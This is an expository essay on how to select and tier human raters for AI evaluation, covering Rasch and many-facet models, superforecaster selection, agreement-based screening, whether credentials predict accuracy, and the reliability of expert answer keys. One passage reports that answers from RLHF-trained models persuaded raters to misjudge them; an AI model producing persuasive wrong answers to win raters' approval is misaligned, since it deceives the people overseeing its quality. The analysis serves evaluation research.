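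An evaluator can look for shared mistakes by checking a random sample of the answers on which all the raters agreed. Many evaluators would send only the disputed answers to a specialist, and so miss the errors that everyone made. The same check is needed with MACE, a related method that treats each rater as sometimes knowing the answer and sometimes guessing.

### Allowing for hard questions and strict raters

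Dawid and Skene's original method assumes that a rater has the same error rates on every answer, however hard the answer is. This is unfair when some raters get harder answers than others. A company might send its hardest answers to its best raters, whose accuracy would then look worse than that of raters who get easy answers.

The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, separates a person's ability from an item's difficulty:

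ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

P is the probability that the person gets the item right, θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When θ equals b, the person has a 50% chance.

Suppose Elena judges only replies about children's doses, which have a difficulty of 1.5, and gets 60% right. Femi judges only replies about adults' doses, which have a difficulty of −0.5, and gets 80% right. A rater's ability here is the log-odds of their accuracy plus the difficulty of the replies, so Elena's is 0.41 + 1.5 = 1.91 and Femi's is 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.89. On a reply with a difficulty of zero, Elena would be right 87% of the time and Femi 71%. With a pass mark of 75% on raw accuracy, the company would promote Femi and turn down Elena.

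The evaluator has to estimate the difficulties from the same data, so some raters must judge both kinds of reply. Otherwise nobody can tell whether Elena did poorly because the replies she judged were hard or because she is a weak rater. The Rasch model also doesn't account for guessing. Other models in the same family, called item response models, can include a minimum chance of being right by luck or let some items separate strong and weak raters more sharply than others.

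Ability in this sense still requires an answer key. Where there isn't one, a version called the many-facet Rasch model can estimate how strict each rater is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to compare nine AI models with people at rating hateful comments. The human ratings came from a collection of 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. The model is:

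ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The left side compares the chance that a rater chooses response k with the chance of choosing the next one down, where higher responses mean more hateful. θₙ is how hateful comment n is, δᵢ is how hard it is to get a high response on question i, αⱼ is the severity of rater j (their reluctance to call something hateful), and τₖ is the extra threshold for response k.

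All nine AI models were less severe than the median person, meaning that they flagged comments more readily. Across a wider set of 33, more capable models tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52). The difference between the nine models and people also varied by question. The models were more likely than expected to label a comment as hate speech overall, but generally less likely to say that it was dehumanising or called for violence or genocide.

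Small changes in the task could also shift severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, would choose the higher of two neighbouring responses fell by a factor of 1.84, which would turn a 50% chance into 35%. The shift was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine models. Redesigning the form could therefore change a rater's track record even if the rater hadn't changed.

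Some of these problems wouldn't have shown up in agreement figures. On the question about violence, the thresholds between the five responses were out of order, so a higher response didn't consistently mean that a comment was more violent. Yet Krippendorff's alpha among the AI models was 0.758, which looks fairly good.

The main benefit for sorting people by expertise is that an evaluator can separate strictness from skill. A pharmacist who demands a warning in every reply will disagree with most colleagues, so she would score poorly on a record based on agreement. The many-facet model would show that she is consistently strict. However, it can't show whether she is *too* strict, because the scale comes from the raters' own judgements. To find out, the evaluator would need to use replies with known answers and estimate her ability instead.

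### How the Good Judgment Project picked its top forecasters

Forecasting provides some of the best evidence that a track record can identify lasting skill. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two years of the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests, so the organisers used credentials before they had any track records.

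They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't.

The project began with 2,246 people in September 2011. After the first year, the organisers took the five best performers from each of 12 experimental groups and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five elite teams. (Mellers and colleagues call them the top 2%, though 60 out of 2,246 is closer to 3%.) These were the average scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

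| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters remained the top performers as a group. If their first-year results had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. In a study of 743 of the project's forecasters, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time".

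AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports less consistency among individuals. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression towards the mean. The two accounts are compatible, since a group's average can stay high while some of its members drop out of the top. The second year is also hard to interpret because the superforecasters worked in elite teams. They had better colleagues than anyone else, so part of their success may have come from being promoted to those teams rather than from their own skill.

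Persistence also improved forecasters' scores. In a comment on the online discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, a participant said that many poor performers had stopped updating their forecasts, while the best ones followed the news and sometimes changed a forecast just before a question closed. An evaluator might be happy to reward this, since good raters are careful, but it means that the record doesn't measure knowledge or judgement alone.

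This kind of selection needs a lot of data. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that an organiser with enough resources should start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. Few teams evaluating AI have thousands of raters. Their questions also have no date on which they resolve, since no event will reveal whether a chatbot gave a patient the right advice about stopping methotrexate before an operation.

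### Agreement with others as a substitute for accuracy

If nobody knows the right answers, an evaluator can simply favour raters whose verdicts resemble everyone else's. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show why this often works for decisions with two options. Suppose two people have accuracies p₁ and p₂, and we compare both with a third person whose accuracy is p. If their mistakes are independent, the expected difference in how often they agree with the third person is:

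S₁ − S₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(2p − 1)

If the third person is right more than half the time, 2p − 1 is positive and the more accurate of the two agrees with that person more often. The same holds for average agreement with a group whose members are right more than half the time on average. In the earlier example, the best of the three raters agrees with the others 58% of the time on average, and the weaker two each do so 55% of the time. The order is right, but the gap is only 3 points, compared with 30 points in accuracy.

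Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four sets of decisions for which they knew the truth, and calculated how closely people's ranking by similarity matched their ranking by accuracy:

| Task | People | Decisions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 15,655 | 0.56 |
| Diagnosing skin cancer from images | 40 dermatologists | 4,320 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting world events (Good Judgment Project) | 90 forecasters | 8,460 | 0.84 |
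| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 members of a study | 99,000 | 0.84 |

Kurvers and colleagues also selected people by similarity on some cases and tested them on others. The selected people did substantially better than average in all four tasks, even when the selection used only a few cases. Good performers tended to make similar judgments, while poor performers were wrong in different ways.

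These are impressive results for a method that needs no answer key, and they cover real medical diagnoses as well as trivia. But people in all four tasks were right well over half the time, and on cases where most of them were wrong, similarity to others no longer indicated accuracy.

Persuasive AI answers can create those cases. In one setting of the 2024 experiment, raters misjudged 58.5% of the answers after RLHF. With an average accuracy of 41.5%, 2p − 1 is −0.17, so a more accurate rater should agree with the others less. The same thing can happen on hard items even if raters do well overall. Suppose eight novices and two experts judge items that novices get right 30% of the time and experts 85%. If their mistakes are independent, each novice will agree with the rest of the group 53% of the time on average and each expert only 40%, so choosing the most typical raters would fill the expert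 tier with novices.

Some evaluators choose raters by track record. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired 36 people with backgrounds in writing to score AI-written texts from 1 to 5. Two people scored each text, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71. For the data they planned to release, the researchers then asked the five raters who had agreed most with the others to re-check all the annotations, which in effect made those five a top tier.

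That may be sensible if the aim is to find scores that most educated readers would accept. But Kurvers and colleagues' findings support it only indirectly, because they studied two-way decisions with known answers, whereas the quality of an essay is partly a matter of taste. Each person's agreement was also probably measured on a modest amount of work. The scoring covered 200 writing tasks with nine texts each, so if the 36 people shared the work equally, each judged the texts for about 11 tasks. Someone could have reached the top five partly by sharing those tasks with like-minded colleagues.

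## Do credentials and titles predict correct judgement?

Sorting raters by credentials assumes that people with degrees, licences or senior titles judge more accurately than people without them. Studies of this assumption seem to conflict. For example, dermatologists were much better than individual crowd raters at diagnosing skin lesions, but journal editors were only slightly better than junior researchers at judging research ideas. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers counted as a credential and how they decided which judgements were correct.

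Raters can declare their own expertise, for instance by ticking a box on a recruitment site, and someone else can verify it, as a regulator does for a pharmacist's licence. Credentials also vary in how closely they match the task, which mattered a lot in GPQA.

The best studies compare raters' judgements with facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Others use an answer key written by experts, which gives expert raters an advantage because they may share training, habits and mistakes with the people who wrote it.

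### Self-declared expertise

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to read 48 Reddit comments each and decide whether "they" meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Hartmann, a linguist, labelled the comments and checked the labelling scheme with a colleague (kappa = 0.83).

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who declared skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
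| Crowdworkers without that background | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Declaring expertise made no difference, but this doesn't mean that studying linguistics is useless for the task. Hartmann suspects that the recruitment site's category was so vague that a fluent speaker who had never studied linguistics could easily have ticked it.

The students did better even though the crowdworkers were native speakers and the students were not. Hartmann also knew the students' training, having recruited them for their results in class. But there were only seven students, and the 12-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which is closer to the task than general linguistics.

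Hartmann then tried choosing people by performance. He removed the students and self-declared experts who scored below chance on a few comments that could only be understood by opening the original discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. These 20 people averaged 78.5%, compared with 70% for the whole pool.

However, he chose them using the same answers he then scored them on. If everyone in the pool had been equally skilled, the top half would still have averaged about 76% by luck alone. The students had the highest average of any group, but only two of the seven passed the filter, so it probably removed some good raters.

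Self-declared skill has been a problem in translation research too. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) quotes an earlier complaint that researchers tend to rely on students and amateurs, "sometimes with an undefined (or self-rated) proficiency" in the languages involved.

### Titles and years of experience

Long careers and impressive titles have been surprisingly poor predictors of correct judgement, although checked credentials should be more informative than self-reported ones. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, studied 123 people at six workshops on health, biosecurity and ecology in Australia and New Zealand. The organisers had chosen them for their training and experience, which ranged from almost none to 50 years.

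Participants introduced themselves, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on a test. Burgman and colleagues used each person's average rating from the other participants as a measure of status. Participants then estimated the answers to between five and ten factual questions from their field, which the researchers could check against sources such as regulatory databases and unpublished results.

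Status did not significantly predict accuracy in any of the workshops, though it correlated with years of experience in all of them (0.49 to 0.84). People rated themselves much as their colleagues did, even where most participants were strangers who had heard only a brief introduction. Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing people is the only way to identify the accurate ones.

Their results are also compatible with a weak relationship. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so only a strong relationship can be reliably detected. Most of the correlations were positive, meaning that higher-status people were more accurate, and their average, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18. A correlation of that size would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, so an evaluator would gain little by ranking raters on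 reputation.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Those with the title of professor or doctor did no better than the others, and neither age nor type of employer made a clear difference. The 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not. The researchers compared seven characteristics on three measures, so this difference could be due to chance.

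In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 editors and editorial board members of academic journals, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, to sort short pitches for management research into four quality tiers. An answer counted as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the work.

| | Senior raters | Junior raters |
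|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy (25% by guessing) | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Pitches judged per person | 8 | 14.5 on average |

The gap of 4.5 percentage points in individual accuracy could be chance, and it almost disappeared when each group voted. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy. But with only eight pitches per editor, individual scores were largely luck, so only a strong relationship would have shown up.

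A small AI model that Gong and colleagues trained on past publications put 59.2% of the pitches in the right journal tier, so the pitches did contain clues. The editors' years of sorting good papers from bad had apparently not taught them to use those clues. It is still fair to object to treating the scores as a measure of editorial skill, because a journal's standing is not the same as the quality of an idea, and the pitches left out the methods and results that editors normally rely on.

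Experience may also change which mistakes people make. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people compared pairs of bumblebee pictures from field guides and could answer "don't know". Those with more years of experience said "don't know" more often (a correlation of 0.54) and gave fewer wrong answers (−0.30). They seem to have given fewer right answers too (−0.27, p = 0.07). Counting only right answers would therefore have favoured the less experienced people, although the more experienced might be a better choice when a mistaken approval could be dangerous.

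### Doctors and crowds

Medical images provide stronger evidence for credentials, although people often cite them as a success for crowds. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation using training performance* compares crowd diagnoses of skin lesions with those of dermatologists. A single crowd rater was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 74.7% for one dermatologist. A vote among eight crowd raters did about as well as a single dermatologist (74.9%), and a vote using all available judgements reached 78.2%.

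These were plain votes, with no attempt to select the best raters, so they show how well voting works but don't show whether credentials predict skill. The fair test of credentials compares one person with one person, and there the dermatologist was ahead by almost 18 percentage points. The crowd of eight should be compared with a vote among eight dermatologists. The gap is approximate because the dermatologists' figure comes from an earlier study.

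Crowds don't always judge as well as experts. The review *The application of crowdsourcing approaches to cancer research* describes volunteers who identified cancer cells in breast tumours about as accurately as trained pathologists. In another study it covers, a crowd did not outperform medical professionals at spotting malignant breast cancer in 569 biopsy images. But the professionals worked faster and more reliably when crowdworkers had marked up the images first, which suggests using the two tiers together.

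### Professional translators and crowd raters

In translation, expert and crowd raters can disagree about which system is best. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-rated English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from a 2020 competition. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, including two or three by people.

Professional translators and crowdworkers scored the translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. Six professionals worked on each language pair, alongside 276 crowdworkers for German and 70 for Chinese. A separate group of professionals marked every error and its severity, and Freitag and colleagues used that group's results as the standard.

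Both groups of professionals ranked all the human translations above all the machine translations. For Chinese, they gave the two human translations 4.34 and 4.29, and the best machine translation 4.03. The crowd ranked a machine translation first (5.11) and the human ones second (5.09) and seventh (5.03). The crowd's scores were higher, and so close together that they hardly distinguished the translations.

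Each segment had three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd. This probably doesn't explain the result, because each average came from well over a thousand ratings. Another possible explanation is that professionals like translations written the way professionals write. The German set included a human translation that deliberately avoided literal wording, which the professionals ranked third and the crowd ranked fifth. The crowd may have mistaken free translation for error, or the professionals may have been more generous to it.

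A job title was not enough to ensure correct judgement, because the rating procedure also matters. The original competition's raters for German were researchers and translators, but they used a different procedure and ranked that same free translation last.

Earlier studies had similar findings. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim, based on bilingual crowdworkers' ratings, that machines had matched human translators. The paper compared professional translators with bilingual people who had no translation qualifications. It also cites work in 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine translations more generously than professionals did.

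*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with much better systems. It compared the original ratings of English–Russian translations from a 2024 competition with new ratings from in-house evaluators, who needed no translation degree, and from 13 professional translators. Both groups had passed much the same screening as the assessors and experts in *Beyond Prompts*.

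| Raters | Median time per translated segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Original competition | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators used almost the same procedure as the original raters but marked five times as many errors. Popov and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing good raters may matter more than the procedure. It is weak evidence for requiring translation degrees, because the larger increase came from people who weren't required to have one. The in-house evaluators also spent over four times as long on each segment, so some of the difference may be due to greater care. Nobody checked independently whether the extra errors were real.

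The 2026 experts did not favour human translators as clearly as the 2021 ones. When Popov and colleagues scored the translations by the number and severity of errors, two machines came slightly ahead of the human version based on the professionals' marks, but the human version came first based on the original raters' marks. The professionals' accuracy and fluency scores, averaged together, placed the human version narrowly first (83.94 against 83.87). So it isn't safe to assume that lay raters always favour machines and experts always favour people.

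*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports a similar split in ratings of news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored the same 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems, on four qualities. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the quality. Yet each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other crowdworkers' scores.

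The crowdworkers agreed with each other, but not about which systems wrote good summaries. Differences between systems explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores and about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right, and the experts had the advantage of a second round in which they saw each other's scores. The crowd's results could also be due to a clerical error, because attaching their scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles would produce much the same pattern.

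### Expertise matched to the task

Search engine researchers have matched judges to tasks unusually closely. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) divided people who judged search results into three tiers. Gold judges were experts in the type of search task and had written the search topics. Silver judges were task experts who had not written the topics, and bronze judges were neither task experts nor topic writers.

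In Bailey and colleagues' study, the three tiers of judges agreed poorly about which documents were relevant. Switching from one tier to another also changed the search systems' scores and rankings by small but consistent amounts. Gold judges have special authority over relevance because they wrote the search topics and know what they wanted to find. Someone who asks a chatbot about methotrexate has no such authority over the correct dose, so the result supports matching raters to questions more strongly for judgements of relevance than for judgements of fact.

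The same issue arises in judging emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three specialists rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The specialists, all co-authors, were two senior communication professors and a junior researcher who had trained with one of them. They answered 21 questions across four sets of criteria, and Kumar and colleagues compared their ratings with crowdworkers'.

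Two experts typically agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.58, a measure that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement between the experts' median rating and the crowd was only 0.33 in the question-by-question results. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In almost half of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding.

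The results so far seem to favour expertise, but six of the questions were about how far a reply would make the person with the problem feel understood or cared for. The people with the problems had rated this themselves, and the crowd agreed with them better than the experts did (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowd and the people seeking support may have inflated their ratings to be polite. That could be true, but a person's own rating of how they felt seems at least as good a standard as an expert's.

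Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, instead looked for *endorsement*, in which a chatbot agrees with the user's explanation or moral judgement, or heightens the user's emotion. For example, a chatbot might tell someone that a friend who cancelled dinner was being cruel, without knowing why the friend cancelled. Users may not want to notice endorsement, which can feel supportive while making a quarrel worse.

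Two raters from a university counselling programme looked for endorsement in replies from GPT-5.6, and 94 lay raters looked for it using a simplified version of the same criteria. The two trained raters agreed on 30 instances. A majority of the lay raters identified 18 of them (60%), but they rarely saw endorsement where both trained raters had found none.

Chi and colleagues also told the model to reply either as a friend or as a therapist. Across a larger set of about 9,000 replies, AI judges found more endorsement in the friend's replies, but lay raters scored the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. An evaluator who asked only whether users liked the replies would have missed the difference in endorsement.

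The trained raters had an easier test than the lay raters because their own verdicts were the answer key. They also agreed only modestly on endorsement (a kappa of 0.40), so another pair might have produced a different list of 30. The study gives a good reason to ask raters about specific behaviour, but only weak evidence that clinical training makes people judge it correctly.

Practical experience can be more relevant to a task than any degree. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked people to say whether a person or an AI had written an article. The researchers knew where each article came from, so they had a reliable answer key. People who rarely or never used language models did badly but were confident in their answers. A majority vote among five people who often used them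 for writing was right on all but one of 300 articles.

Those five were frequent users, but Russell and colleagues also singled them out for their high accuracy, so they may be more accurate than a typical frequent user. The study also doesn't show how well people with relevant degrees but little practice would have done. Still, the skill seems to have come from ordinary use, since the researchers did not train anyone or tell them which answers were wrong.

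### Why feedback matters

Burgman and colleagues suggest that whether experience helps depends on feedback. Weather forecasters get better with practice because they make definite predictions, colleagues know who made each one, and the weather shows within days whether it was right. Experts whose feedback is weak or slow can repeat the same mistake for decades while gaining seniority.

The other studies fit this explanation fairly well. The researchers did not measure feedback, so the feedback entries below are inferences from each kind of work.

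| Raters | Kind of credential | Prompt feedback in their usual work | Advantage over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in Hartmann | Self-declared, loose match | Unlikely | None |
| High-status scientists in Burgman and colleagues | Partly verified, loose match | Varies | Weak at best |
| Editors in Gong and colleagues | Verified, fairly close match | Slow and ambiguous | Small at best |
| Dermatologists in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation using training performance* | Verified, close match | Often, from biopsies | Large |
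| Translators in Freitag and colleagues | Verified, close match | Some, from editors and clients | Large, but other translators set the standard |
| Counselling-trained raters in Chi and colleagues | Verified, close match | Little about long-term effects | Unclear, because their verdicts were the key |
| Frequent users in Russell and colleagues | Practice, very close match | Constant | Large |

The frequent ChatGPT users had something like feedback, although the researchers gave them none. Someone who writes with a chatbot sees a great deal of text that they know came from an AI, which is much like studying examples with the answers attached. An editor who rejects a paper, by contrast, may never find out whether it deserved to be published.

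The raters who got prompt feedback also had credentials or practice that closely matched the task, so either the feedback or the match could explain their success. A study could separate the two by, for example, comparing pharmacists who learn promptly about their mistakes with pharmacists who don't but who have the same licence and do similar work.

An evaluator choosing raters can reasonably ask how soon people in the applicant's job usually discover the kind of mistake the task involves. A hospital pharmacist who fails to notice that methotrexate has been prescribed daily instead of weekly may hear about it from a nurse that afternoon. A pharmacist who writes patient leaflets might never hear about a misleading sentence. Both hold the same licence, but the first has had far more chances to learn from errors like those in chatbot replies.

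Evaluators can also supply feedback themselves, by showing raters the correct answers afterwards or letting them discuss their answers with each other. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, participants' estimates became substantially more accurate on average after they saw and discussed each other's answers. The average of a group's revised estimates was usually at least as good as the first estimate of its most highly regarded member. But discussion can also spread mistakes, so it doesn't replace checking answers against the facts.

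### A trial of all four methods

No published study appears to have placed the same raters separately by credentials, an entrance test, hidden questions and a track record, then compared which placement best predicted their later accuracy.

Suppose that an evaluator recruits 400 people to judge chatbot replies about medicines. Half have a pharmacy or medical licence, which the evaluator verifies, and the others don't. The trial could run as follows:

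1. Record each person's licence, specialism and years in practice.
2. Give everyone the same entrance test, and let everyone continue whatever their score.
3. Have them judge ordinary replies for a month, with known-answer items hidden among them.
4. Build a track record by having specialists re-check a random sample of each person's verdicts on the ordinary replies.
5. Give everyone a final set of new replies, including persuasive wrong ones, with a key based on official dosing instructions and other sources that don't depend on the raters.

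The evaluator would take the top 100 people under each method and compare the four groups' accuracy on the final set. Everyone must be allowed to continue so that the evaluator can see how many good raters the entrance test would have turned away. The final replies must also be new, to avoid rewarding luck as Hartmann's selection did.

The methods could also be useful in combination, which the evaluator could test by fitting an equation such as:

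final accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × credential + b₂ × test score + b₃ × hidden-item score + b₄ × track record

Each *b* shows how much one kind of evidence adds when the others stay the same. If b₁ were large with only credentials in the equation but fell close to zero once the test score was added, a licence would provide little information beyond the score. If b₁ stayed large, the licence would reflect something the test didn't measure.

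The trial would need many more people than most of the studies above. If the true correlation between credentials and accuracy were 0.18, the average in Burgman and colleagues' workshops, the trial would need about 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference between two methods could take even more. The evaluator would also need to compare the methods' costs and delays.

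Hartmann's study comes closest to a proper trial, because self-declared experts, students of known ability and a group chosen by performance all did the same task. But he had only seven students, gave no separate entrance test, and chose the high performers after they had done the task. A proper trial would be expensive, partly because the evaluator would have to pay hundreds of people for a month, including many it would normally turn away.

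## Can the answer key be trusted?

Entrance tests, hidden questions and most track records depend on an answer key, and a mistake in the key penalises the raters who get that item right. Defenders of credentials object more broadly that the only possible key for hard or open-ended work is expert opinion, so a test just measures how closely raters agree with whoever wrote the key. OpenAI's and Meta's screening largely measured this kind of agreement.

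The objection is right about some kinds of work, but people can check the answers to many hard questions without relying on anyone's authority. Where expert opinion is the only standard, one expert's opinion is often too unreliable to serve as an answer key.

### Gold, silver, bronze and block

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tried to find workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who could reliably judge summaries of articles. They tested 200 people in four rounds of 50. All were in the United States, with more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 99%.

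After some training, each worker read three documents with one summary each. They answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, such as whether it was free of grammatical errors and whether everything in it came from the document. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' answers with their own. The last document included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick particular answers, which caught people who weren't reading.

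| Grade | Rule | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Passed the attention check and made no mistakes | 8 |
| Silver | Passed the attention check and made one mistake | 18 |
| Bronze | Passed the attention check and made more than one mistake | 112 |
| Block | Failed the attention check | 62 |

Only the 26 gold and silver workers could go on to the second stage, which had ten tasks of about five minutes each. In each task, workers scored four summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they captured the most important information. Nineteen people started and 12 finished, four of them gold and eight silver. Everyone who finished passed, regardless of how good their scores were. One of the 12 usually submitted scores in less time than most people would need to read the article.

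The two stages cost $514 in pay and fees, or $42.80 for each of the 12 workers found. The cost was low partly because the first test paid only about $2 an hour.

Zhang and colleagues then invited the 12 to do the main task, comparing 120 summaries with reference summaries. For each pair, workers scored from 1 to 5 how much of each summary's information appeared in the other. Eight finished within a week, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.534. Among 276 workers who met the same basic requirements but had not taken the tests, it was 0.080.

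Zhang and colleagues also tried to pick out good raters from those 276 afterwards, using MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). MACE estimates how often each rater knows the answer, based on the pattern of agreement among raters, and the evaluator then keeps the raters whose estimate is above a cutoff.

| Method | Agreement (alpha) | Average raters per task | Tasks with at least one rater |
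|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage screening | 0.534 | 8 | 30 of 30 |
| MACE, cutoff 0.5 | 0.380 | 2.4 | 30 of 30 |
| MACE, cutoff 0.6 | 0.472 | 1.9 | 27 of 30 |
| MACE, cutoff 0.7 | 0.754 | 1.2 | 18 of 30 |

With the strictest cutoff, the MACE workers agreed with each other more than the screened workers did, but 12 of the 30 tasks had no raters left. MACE also selects workers partly by how much they agree, so high agreement is not surprising. The method is expensive because the evaluator pays everyone before discarding most of the work. Zhang and colleagues put the cost at $175 per worker with the lowest cutoff, compared with $27 for the screened workers.

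### Did the selected workers get the answers right?

Those agreement figures don't measure whether the workers were right, so Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' median scores with experts' median scores on 50 randomly chosen scoring questions. The rank correlation was 0.03 for the screened workers and 0.10 for the MACE workers.

The 95% confidence interval for the screened workers' agreement with the experts ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show that the workers were useless. At the top of that range, they would have been fairly good judges, and at the bottom they would have tended to score good summaries low and bad ones high. Only an interval close to zero on both sides would show that their scores were unrelated to the experts'. The interval also overlaps almost entirely with the one for MACE (−0.56 to 0.69), so the comparison doesn't show which method found more accurate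 people.

The published interval is also suspiciously wide. It is what we would expect from about 10 questions, whereas with 50 it should run from about −0.25 to 0.31. Zhang and colleagues list the scores for all 50 questions, and recalculating from these gives a correlation of about 0.33 for the screened workers (with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55) and 0.07 for the MACE workers. If the list is right, the screening selected for some accuracy. But if the eight workers' mistakes had been independent, workers who agreed with each other that well should have had a correlation with the experts much higher than 0.33.

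Some of the screened workers' shared mistakes are obvious without an expert. One summary, about the birth of two red panda cubs, matched the reference word for word except that it said "in the Isle of Man" instead of "on". The workers gave it a median score of 2 out of 5 for how much of the reference it covered. Another summary consisted of the sentence "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight", while the reference was about chief executives who avoid the press. The workers gave it a median score of 5, meaning that everything in the summary also appeared in the reference, while the experts gave it 1.

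The screening could easily have let such mistakes through, because the first stage checked a handful of answers on a different kind of question and the second checked only persistence. The workers may also have misunderstood the scale in the same way, which would have raised their agreement while making their scores worse. The experts' alpha was 0.52, so they agreed among themselves about as well as the workers did, yet the two groups often disagreed with each other. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee correctness, and suggest adding a correctness check to the second stage.

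### One expert is a poor key

Experts' answers can serve as the key only if the experts mostly agree. Zhang and colleagues also gave their second-stage task to three researchers in language processing, who agreed with each other less than the gold and silver workers did (an alpha of 0.201, compared with 0.396).

Counselling is a harder case. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked 15 experts to rate 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, with AI playing both counsellor and client. The experts, eleven of whom had at least ten years' experience, scored each session from 1 to 5 on five scales, including empathy and overall quality.

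A single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the scales, which means that only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in individual scores came from differences between the sessions. The rest came from differences between the experts or from chance. On the fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing, reliability was 0.03.

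Averaging helps, because the experts' individual quirks partly cancel out. If one expert has reliability *r*, the average of *k* experts has reliability:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kiuchi and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings on the four most reliable of their five scales. These match the formula for a panel of 15, but only 8 to 10 experts rated each session. For nine experts, the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 12 to 16 experts on these scales and about 130 on the fifth.

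Better preparation might reduce those numbers. Kiuchi and colleagues chose not to train the experts to use the scales the same way, and the simulated clients put up so little resistance that the fifth scale had little to measure. But a larger panel can't remove a mistake that most experts share, and Kiuchi and colleagues don't treat their panel's average as free of error.

Even if defenders of credentials are right that expert opinion is the only possible answer key for counselling, an evaluator can't hire one well-qualified counsellor and treat that person's verdicts as correct. The evaluator needs a panel, and comparing each expert's verdicts with the rest of the panel's would show that some experts are much closer to the consensus than others, whatever their qualifications.

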